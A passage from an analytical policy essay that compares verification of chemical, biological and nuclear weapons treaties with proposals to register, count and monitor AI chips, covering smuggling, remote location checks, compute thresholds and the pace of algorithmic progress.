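Chemical weapons precursors have some of the properties that make a material suitable for counting. Tucker's *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention* puts a militarily significant quantity of chemical agent at 80 to 1,000 tonnes, depending on the type. The volume of precursors needed is directly proportional to the amount of agent, so making 100 tonnes of nerve agent takes a large volume of precursors. A full-scale plant also needs a fairly large industrial site.

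Chemical precursors are hard to account for because the civil industry is so large. Suppose a country's factories handle 100,000 tonnes of a precursor each year and inspectors can measure the total to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is then 1,000 tonnes, so enough for a large arsenal could be diverted without detection. Large plutonium plants have a similar problem, but there are few of them, whereas Tucker describes plants that could make chemical agents as "ubiquitous".

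A precursor can also disappear for legitimate reasons. A fuel factory can't change the amount of uranium it handles, but a precursor is usually a compound, and a reaction can use it up. If a factory turns 50 tonnes of it into pesticide, inspectors have to check the pesticide, and perhaps the waste as well, because the precursor no longer exists.

The convention therefore relies on declarations and inspections rather than a complete balance of the world's chemicals. Governments declare relevant plants, inspectors visit them, and a member can request a challenge inspection of a place it suspects. Inspectors can also look for the weapon itself. Nerve agents leave distinctive breakdown products that may last for weeks or even years, and cleaning every trace out of a plant is difficult. Most chemical products are not highly secret, although companies worry about revealing manufacturing processes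 they haven't patented or can't patent.

### Organisms that grow from a trace

Pathogens, the microbes that cause disease, fail the test of conservation because someone can grow a large quantity from a tiny seed culture in a fermenter, a tank of nutrients. A milligram of bacteria that doubled every hour would become nearly 17 kg in a day, assuming enough nutrients and a big enough tank. Tucker puts a militarily significant quantity of a biological agent at a few kilograms to tens of kilograms.

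Nobody would notice a missing milligram of a pathogen, and the laboratory it came from could grow a replacement. Many pathogens also occur in nature, so someone seeking one might not need to steal it from a laboratory. Tucker therefore considers limits on the quantity of biological agents technically unworkable, both for individual facilities and for whole countries.

The other properties are weak too. The range of possible agents is almost unlimited, so no particular one is necessary. A vaccine maker may grow a dangerous microbe for good reasons, and could convert its plant to weapons production in about a week. Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, adds that automatic cleaning systems could remove all traces of an agent in a few hours, though his earlier paper says that advanced techniques might still find leftover DNA.

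The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no formal inspection system. Two reported reasons for this are unrelated to how fast bacteria grow. MIT Technology Review reports that negotiators considered verification unnecessary because they thought the weapons had little military value, and Cross (2021) writes that American officials doubted the Soviet Union would accept any on-site verification.

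Governments later tried to add inspections. In 2001, talks among 56 countries produced a 210-page draft that provided for declarations of relevant plants, routine visits and investigations at short notice. A committee of American officials found 37 serious problems with it and concluded that it would endanger legitimate research on defences against biological weapons, expose trade secrets, and still fail to stop a country from getting an arsenal. The last objection is partly about biology. The first two concern access, and West German companies had raised a similar objection about nuclear fuel. The draft needed everyone's consent, and the United States rejected it.

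Some specialists think the technical difficulties are exaggerated. VERTIC's *Verification and monitoring of human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins* says inspectors proved the relevant methods in Iraq. The Iraq experience is good evidence that inspectors can investigate a biological programme, but the inspectors there after the 1991 war had powers that few governments would accept voluntarily. Tucker thought counting was hopeless, but he still favoured short-notice visits and challenge inspections because he thought they would deter some violations. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes watching for signs of weapons work, including environmental and medical evidence, instead of relying only on lists of pathogens.

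### Knowledge of how to build a centrifuge

A pathogen has a physical location, but knowledge can spread without anything leaving the place it came from. When A. Q. Khan copied Urenco's centrifuge blueprints, the originals stayed in the Netherlands, so inspectors counting them every week would have found none missing. Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran and Libya, and Pakistan still had its own copies of the designs.

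Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every country could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. His evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and once-secret American and British studies. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he said the technical barrier had slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme is still hard, and he thinks this held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

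Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why countries want the bomb. Most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. This weakens the case for crediting inspection for keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries small, since many countries may have decided that a bomb wasn't worth the trouble. But a country that knows how to build centrifuges still needs uranium to put in them, so accounting for uranium remains useful after the designs have spread.

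### Where fissile material falls short

Producers were scarce partly because of the technology then in use. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes Kemp's description of the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

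The comparison is uneven because the smaller plant produces much less. Power use per square metre is a fairer measure of how easy a plant is to find. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), put it at about 160 watts for a centrifuge plant, similar to a restaurant, and 10,000 watts for the older kind. Infrared cameras can't pick out the centrifuge plant, and it leaks too little gas to be detected from more than a few kilometres away. The consultants of 1946 had allowed for something like this, noting that the huge size of the Oak Ridge plants was "not a law of nature", though they thought such plants would probably always be huge.

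The line between permitted and forbidden use is also blurred, because making reactor fuel takes most of the effort needed to make bomb material. According to Physics Today, a plant with 5,904 early-model centrifuges and some rearranged pipework could make a little over 90 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, or about three times as much from uranium already enriched to 3.5 per cent. NPEC (2004), an American research group, estimated an even larger saving, with only a fifth of the effort remaining.

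With enough centrifuges, a government could turn reactor fuel into a bomb's worth of material so quickly that even a correct report from inspectors might come too late for other governments to respond. Physics Today suggests storing enriched uranium away from the plant, as an oxide that centrifuges can't use directly, and tracking the unenriched gas from the factory that makes it, so that a secret plant would be harder to supply. Neither measure would stop a large plant from starting with natural uranium.

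A stricter rule can make the line clearer. The NPT doesn't limit enrichment levels or stockpiles, but the 2015 agreement with Iran, which is no longer in force, limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, as Hürriyet Daily News notes, and capped the size of the stockpile. By June 2025 Iran had nearly 50 times the enriched uranium the agreement allowed, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Inspectors could measure that excess without knowing whether Iran had decided to build a bomb.

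Plutonium itself has a mixed score, as the table shows.

| Property | Plutonium | INF missiles | Chemical precursors | Pathogens | Centrifuge designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Only jointly with enriched uranium | Yes, the missile is the banned weapon | Mostly | No, many alternatives | No, plutonium is another route |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No longer |
| Conservation | Yes, apart from slow decay | Yes | Partly, reactions use them up | No | No |
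| Detectability | Good, but imprecise in bulk | Good | Good | Poor | None |
| Stable dangerous amount | About 8 kg, though disputed | One missile | Tonnes | No, a trace can grow | No, one copy is enough |
| Recognisable forbidden use | Partly | Yes, after the deadline | Partly | Poor | Poor |
| Acceptable access | Yes, with limits | Yes, on equal terms | Yes, with limits | Not so far | No practical way to check |

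## Counting AI chips

A finished AI chip can carry a serial number, so inspectors could in principle count chips the way they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. Getting a complete list of chips to check is harder. The makers are the obvious place to start because there are few of them.

### A short list of makers

Several companies contribute to each chip. One, such as Nvidia, designs the circuits. A factory, called a fab, prints them onto silicon discs with lithography machines, which use light to project extremely fine patterns. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, and a server company builds the packaged chip into a computer.

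According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. It also does much of the packaging. ASML of the Netherlands is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory. Design is less concentrated. Nvidia leads, but Google, AMD and others also design AI chips.

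In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He concludes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material.

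The comparison is a little unfair to the nuclear side. Dual-use items, such as the inverters Pakistan bought, have ordinary industrial uses, so one would expect many companies to make them. Very few countries can sell a whole reprocessing plant, and an AI data centre also needs transformers and cooling equipment that many companies make. But an inspector counting chips mainly needs to know how many fabs make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of fabs making cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20.

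A register based on the records of Nvidia and TSMC would miss the AI chips that Chinese companies, notably Huawei, design and Chinese fabs make. US policy has mixed effects on how many of these chips China produces. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip that Washington let it ship there, and that Congress is close to passing the Match Act, which would further restrict sales of chip-making tools. A shortage of tools slows Chinese production, but a shortage of foreign chips gives China a strong reason to expand it.

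AI chips can be a chokepoint only if they have few producers. They currently do, but this could change faster than it did for enriched uranium. An agency could prepare by also counting chip-making machines, in China and elsewhere, as Baker suggests.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

In 2023 Baker worked out how inspectors might keep a full account of AI chips, mostly with methods they already apply to nuclear plants and missiles. He meant to show that it could be done, not to recommend it.

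Each government would report every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory to an international body, giving the chip's unique identifier, specifications and location. Owners could keep data-centre chips only at fabs, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, except for a limited time in transit between them.

The account starts at the fab. Instruments on the machines record how much they produce, and inspectors at the gates check what leaves. Inspectors also compare the fab's purchases of materials with its reported output. Some chips always come out faulty, so this comparison can't be exact, and a dishonest fab could report good chips as rejects unless someone checks the rejects too.

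Cameras and satellite-positioning devices then track the shipment. The data centre that receives the chips must keep them for a minimum period. Otherwise its operator could explain missing chips by claiming they had just been sent elsewhere.

At the data centre, inspectors pick identifiers at random from the declared list, and the operator must produce those chips. To look for chips that are not on the list, inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips around during the visit. When a chip reaches the end of its life, either inspectors watch it being destroyed or the owner stores it until it is too old to be useful.

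The book-keeping is the same as at a reactor. A data centre that starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000, ships 3,000 and destroys 1,000 should end with 21,000. If a full count finds 20,990, ten chips are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference.

Later proposals add to this outline. Scher and Thiergart would register who owns each chip and update the record at every resale. They think a register and physical counts would be feasible within a year, given the political will. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report" modelled on the itemised list that a nuclear plant gives the IAEA. A data centre would confidentially list its chips and its memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand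 it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest rule. Its draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that people in this field often use as a unit. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would not affect hobbyists, but a university with a few dozen chips would have to move them to a monitored site.

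### Checking 60 chips

Suppose 5 per cent of the chips declared at a site are missing. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 95 per cent chance of being there, so the chance that 60 picks all turn out to be there is 0.95^60, or just under 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent.

The number of checks inspectors need hardly depends on the size of the site. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, 60 random checks give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only 0.5 per cent are missing, inspectors need about 600 checks for the same chance.

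A smuggler might try to exploit this by taking 500 chips from each of 20 sites that have 100,000 chips each, for a total of 10,000. But inspectors can treat all 2 million chips as one list and spread 600 checks across it, about 30 per site. They would probably miss the theft at any particular site, but would still have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip overall.

Plutonium in bulk is much harder to account for than chips. At the reprocessing plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, an annual balance could reliably detect only losses of about 264 kg or more, and extra samples would not necessarily help. With chips, more checks always give more confidence, and checking every chip gives an exact answer. A thief also can't take 2 per cent of every chip, as one could take 2 per cent of the plutonium powder from every container.

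Inspectors must check that the chips are real. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that, according to US prosecutors, a smuggling ring used replica servers to fool inspections. Besides reading the label, inspectors should therefore send each chip an electronic challenge that only a genuine chip can answer. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's monitoring software includes a check of this kind for the company's two newest generations of chips, but not for the older generation that includes the H100.

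Chips meet the conservation test better than plutonium does, because they don't multiply, decay or stick to the inside of pipes. They are also easy to detect at close range, if inspectors can authenticate them.

### What the inspections would cost

Baker used very rough figures to compare the cost of inspecting chips with that of the IAEA's work. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, and presumably far fewer had cutting-edge AI chips.

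To estimate how many chips inspectors would need to check, he assumed that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, hidden among 2.5 billion, a total he deliberately set far too high. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the violation. By his estimate, the IAEA already checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year. If there were only 10 million chips, inspectors would need to check about 2,300, by his formula, to detect a violation involving 10,000 of them.

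He also estimated the cost of interrupting work. Even if AI chips produced the world's entire economic output, and each check put 100 chips out of use for a day, the loss would be 0.006 per cent of that output. He puts the equivalent loss from nuclear inspections at 0.002 per cent.

These estimates leave out cameras, secure transport and the search for hidden sites, among other costs, and they assume that fabs can keep working during inspections. The number of sites would also rise steeply if inspectors had to visit every group of 17 chips. But the estimates are generous enough in other ways to suggest that the cost of checking declared chips is not a good reason to reject the idea.

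### Chips already sold

A register that records chips as they leave the factory misses every chip sold before the register began. Scher and Thiergart noted in November 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody was tracking them centrally. Two years later, Nvidia said its monitoring software covered more than 100,000 chips (Infobae, *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar*, 2026), which is at most a few per cent of even the 2024 stock.

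An agency would have to reconstruct the rest from sales records, much as inspectors reconstructed South Africa's uranium production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the makers' records show 10 million chips sold and owners declare 9.8 million. The other 200,000 might be scrapped, forgotten in warehouses or running in a secret data centre. That is only 2 per cent of the total, but enough for 20 of the smaller violations that Baker considered. The opening balance would therefore be uncertain, even though inspectors can count chips individually.

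This problem fades faster for chips than for plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so an unexplained shortage from 1977 is as worrying today as it was then. Chips wear out, and newer ones outperform them. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, the chips sold before the register opened would provide only an eighth of it after three years, even if they all still worked. But they could still do as much computing as before, so they would stop mattering only if dangerous models needed more computing than they could provide.

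Rapid replacement also makes more work for the people keeping the register, who have to record every delivery, repair, resale and disposal. Each of these events is an opportunity to remove a chip from the records while it still exists.

### Smuggling

The US already uses export controls to try to keep advanced chips out of China. In the replica-server case, which US prosecutors brought in March 2026, an intermediary company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Exame reports that servers worth about $510 million allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes, through Taiwan and South-East Asia, within a few weeks in spring 2025. That sum would buy about 16,000 H100s at the 2025 price. The real number of chips may be quite different, since servers contain other parts and newer chips cost more, but it could easily exceed the 10,000 chips in Baker's smaller violation.

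Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions a November 2025 indictment over chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia. A US senator's office says reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to the 2026 news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence that chips are being diverted, according to Infobae.

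None of these figures is an estimate of all smuggling. Indictments are allegations, and they cover only the cases that investigators found. They also provide little evidence about how well a register would work because, as with India's CIRUS reactor, nobody was keeping an account that could show the loss. The alleged replicas do suggest that smugglers will go to a lot of trouble to defeat an inspection.

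### Finding a chip from a distance

Checking a chip's location remotely would reduce the need for visits. In the usual method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No message can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, perhaps to a country.

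The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, or another computer could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government, and estimated that secure location checks would take two to four years to develop. A chip disconnected from the internet doesn't reply. A missing reply, like a broken seal, gives inspectors a reason to visit but doesn't prove that the chip has been moved.

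Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when first released. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because it was optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing on its chips) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing or said when the rule will start. The rule also won't help with a buyer who never intended to run a legitimate cloud business.

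Congress is considering a legal requirement, the Chip Security Act. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. He told MIT Technology Review that they never put this in writing (as relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia's later decision to require its own software makes his account more believable.

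The committee's version of the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some mechanism for detecting diversion. Periodic audits or inventories would be enough, without remote tracking. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, because the calculation with 60 chips assumes that nobody can borrow chips from another site to replace missing ones before inspectors arrive.

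The bill also covers only chips that leave the United States, and the results would go to the US government. An international agency that relied on the bill would have no count of the chips inside the United States.

### Data centres that nobody declares

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. It needs a lot of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Satellites can photograph the construction, the power lines and the cooling equipment. Baker mentions that analysts looking for nuclear plants use infrared images to find hot buildings, or look for roofs where snow doesn't settle, and the same methods should work for a data centre.

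Smaller sites are much less conspicuous. According to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 chips in one place would need about 120 megawatts, but if they were split evenly among 20 sites, each site could look like an ordinary data centre. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and satellite pictures are unlikely to show which ones contain AI chips.

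Hidden sites are also getting easier to power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, computing that needs 6 megawatts now would need about 1.5 in three years. Uranium enrichment also came to need less power when centrifuges replaced the huge wartime plants, but that took decades.

Scher and Thiergart therefore think that detecting data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that an agreement shouldn't depend on it. They would rather track the chips, because with a good register, the owner of a hidden data centre would have to take chips from a declared site, make them secretly or use old ones that nobody registered. Counting declared uranium makes a secret enrichment plant harder to supply in the same way, although there were never millions of unregistered units of uranium already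 in private hands.

People who know about a hidden data centre may be easier to find than the building itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking known ones, and suggests using whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. If the House also passes it, the results will provide some evidence of how much such rewards uncover.

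From a distance, then, chips are hard to detect. They emit no telltale particles, and an ordinary-looking building can hold thousands of them.

### Letting the inspectors in

An inspector can count chips using only their identifiers and proof that they are genuine, but even this reveals some information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that information as basic as a data centre's location or capacity could expose strategic secrets. Scher and Thiergart point out that a rule covering every medium-sized data centre would include those that run governments' classified networks, so they prefer a rule that covers only AI chips. Such a rule would reduce the problem but not remove it, because armed forces use AI chips too.

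No government has yet agreed to an international count of its chips, so it is unknown whether governments would allow the access that a count requires. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they follow an international agency's safeguards. The United States used much the same approach in the 1960s to get its partners to accept IAEA inspectors, and Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds also depends on customers wanting to keep buying.

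This would work best on countries that have to import their chips. It would do little to constrain the United States, whose companies design most of them, and would constrain China less and less as its own production grows. Scher and colleagues describe these two countries as the centres of most frontier AI development. The NPT could still work with its five nuclear-weapon states exempt, but an AI agency that exempted the United States and China would miss most of what it was supposed to inspect.

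## How much computing matters, and what declared chips are used for

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how many missing chips should worry them. For plutonium, the IAEA plans around a significant quantity of 8 kg. The nearest equivalent in AI is a compute threshold, the number of operations above which a training run counts as potentially dangerous and becomes subject to some rule.

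### From operations to chips

According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25.

To turn this into a number of chips, take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose this one achieves 40 per cent of its maximum. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs

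10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and a run at the EU threshold needs about 3,200 over the same period. Spread over a year, the larger run would need only about 8,000 chips. Taking longer doesn't reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb, so the IAEA can count kilograms, but an AI agency would have to count chip-days.

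*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed international agreements that name a figure for banning training runs. Their thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, or from about 320 chips to 320,000 for a 90-day run. The strictest, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would ban runs at 10^24 operations and monitor them from 10^22. It would also let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the ban threshold, but only 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold.

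Critics of the IAEA argue about whether its 8 kg threshold for plutonium should be 4 kg. Proposed computing thresholds for AI differ by a factor of a thousand, because nobody can calculate how much computing makes a model dangerous. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule about the number of operations may not capture what governments want to prevent. Scher and Thiergart use such thresholds as a stand-in because they think the field understands AI safety too poorly to write a better rule.

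Some American politicians and companies are proposing other tests. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), would set a developer's duties according to what its system can do. A bill proposed by the AI company Anthropic would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026). Neither is law. Under rules like these, inspectors could check a company's accounts or test its models, but they couldn't work out from the rules how many missing chips matter.

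### How fast the number shrinks

Developers keep reaching the same capability with less computing. People call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. If the computing required falls threefold each year, the training run that needs 32,000 chips now will need about 3,600 in two years. If it falls sixfold each year, the run will need about 900. By comparison, if the significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, had fallen threefold each year, it would have been less than 1 kg after two years.

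The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They first looked at families of models trained by the same recipe, to see how much extra computing alone improves a model. A model's score rose by about 0.168 each time its training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). They then estimated that better methods and data would raise the best models' scores by about 0.297 a year even if training compute stayed fixed. To get the same gain from computing alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

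e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The 0.168 is the weak point because it is an average over only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series. One family implies a fourfold reduction each year and another implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the yearly reduction could be anywhere from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50.

Other estimates vary just as much. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of only 1.6 times a year, but he holds the training data and model size fixed, so his figure leaves out any gain from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of between 3 and 4 times a year.

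The estimate at the high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works. It takes a level of capability that some model has already reached and measures the yearly fall in the least computing anyone has needed to match it. Catching up is easier than being first, partly because a developer can train a new model on the answers of an existing one. But the rate of catching up is the relevant one for an inspectorate trying to keep a known danger from spreading.

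Anson Ho reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found published estimates of the efficiency gain ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is about 10 times, and he is 80 per cent confident that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He is uneasy about his guess because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, don't look different enough to explain the millionfold gain that 10 times a year would imply.

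| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Estimate from | Chips needed after two years (32,000 now) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 12,500 |
| 3 times | Lowest of the three in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3,600 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 900 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 320 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 9 |

I wouldn't treat the last row as a forecast, because a rate that high may not last two years. But even Ho's 80 per cent range runs from 8,000 chips down to 13. An agency can't plan inspections around a figure that uncertain, and would have to revise it constantly. Faster chips reduce the number further. Inspectors can correct for faster chips by counting in H100-equivalents, but a chip's specifications don't show how good its owner's training methods are.

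A smaller number of chips is also easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, because it needs a large cooling plant that looks odd on a building of its size. At 1,000, the cooling plant looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container. With sixfold progress, a run that needs a conspicuous site today could fit in an ordinary-looking building within two years. The 10,000 figure rests on one study of public satellite pictures, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

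### Other ways around a threshold

A threshold works best for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to guess the next word. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which uses the chips in nearly the same way as answering customers' questions. Ho writes that existing estimates of progress don't fully capture this stage, because developers publish too little about how much computing it takes. The treaty by Scher and colleagues gives such later training its own limit of 10^23 operations, a tenth of its main limit, presumably because a little extra training can make a permitted model much more capable.

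Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that if dangerous results needed a lot of this computing, they might still require a large data centre that inspectors already watch. He worries more about a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. If inspectors failed to prevent the training, they would have to watch almost every small group of AI chips in the world.

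Someone could also split a training run between sites. Seven data centres with 5,000 chips each would be enough for the 32,000-chip run, and each would need only about 6 megawatts, making it too small for satellites to spot reliably. The sites would have to exchange updates to the model over long distances, which slows training, but researchers keep finding ways to exchange less. Scher and Thiergart expect honest developers to keep using a few big sites and cheats to spread out, so they think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

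Barnett lists some possible responses. An agreement could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters or lower the number of chips they may contain. Internet providers could look for the traffic that distributed training produces, although a competent cheat might disguise it. He also thinks governments would have to restrict research into more efficient training if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. To enforce this, inspectors might interview researchers regularly about their work. The NPT has no comparable requirement, and restrictions on research would be at least as hard to verify as a ban on centrifuge designs.

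### Whether the biggest models still need the most chips

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They think inspectors should watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before others reproduce those models. The falling number of chips needed for a given capability matters less for this purpose, provided that the most advanced models still need the most computing.

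So far, developers generally seem to have used their efficiency gains to build better models, not just cheaper ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, those models would be about 3,000 times larger by 2030.

There may also be a technical reason for this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some improvements save more computing at larger scales. Ho cites its example of switching from an older language model design to the transformer, which nearly all current models use. The switch cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 in experiments of 10^15 operations, and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. If this holds generally, whoever has the most chips also gains the most from better methods. But the largest experiments used about 10^18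 operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. Ho also notes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is some evidence that the link is weakening.

I think the argument succeeds, but it supports an agency with a different job from the IAEA's. Suppose the largest runs use 10^26 operations today and grow fivefold each year, while the computing needed for any given capability falls threefold each year. After two years, the largest runs will use 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and matching a model that took 10^26 today will take about 1.1 × 10^25. If the agency raises its threshold to follow the largest runs, it will ignore runs 225 times smaller that reproduce today's dangers. That is acceptable only if defences against those dangers are ready by then. If it leaves the threshold at 10^26, it will have far more models to deal with.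 Mondaq reports that only a handful exceed that level now, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The IAEA has never faced this choice, because a bomb of the 1945 design still needs about 6 kg of plutonium and is as destructive as it was then.

### Why a count of chips is not enough

Even with a perfect threshold and a complete register, inspectors would know only what the chips could do. Enriching reactor fuel to weapons grade changes the uranium in a way that instruments can detect. But a chip used to train a forbidden model for 90 days is no different afterwards from one used to answer customers' queries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes computing power as much more "dual-use" than fissile material for reasons like this.

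A chip count gives an upper limit on how much computing a site can do, and proposals for "compute accounting" build on it. The operator accounts for what the chips did, and inspectors check that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. For example, a data centre with 40,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-days available over 90 days, and a run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million. If the operator can show that 3.4 million went on permitted work, the remaining 200,000 are enough for only about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the data centre did not carry out such a run in that period.

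The unexplained 200,000 chip-days are like the material unaccounted for (MUF) at a nuclear plant, and pose the same problem. If better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous model by a factor of 36, as two years of sixfold annual progress would, the unexplained chip-days would be enough to train two such models. The accounts would have to become more exact every year to stay as useful.

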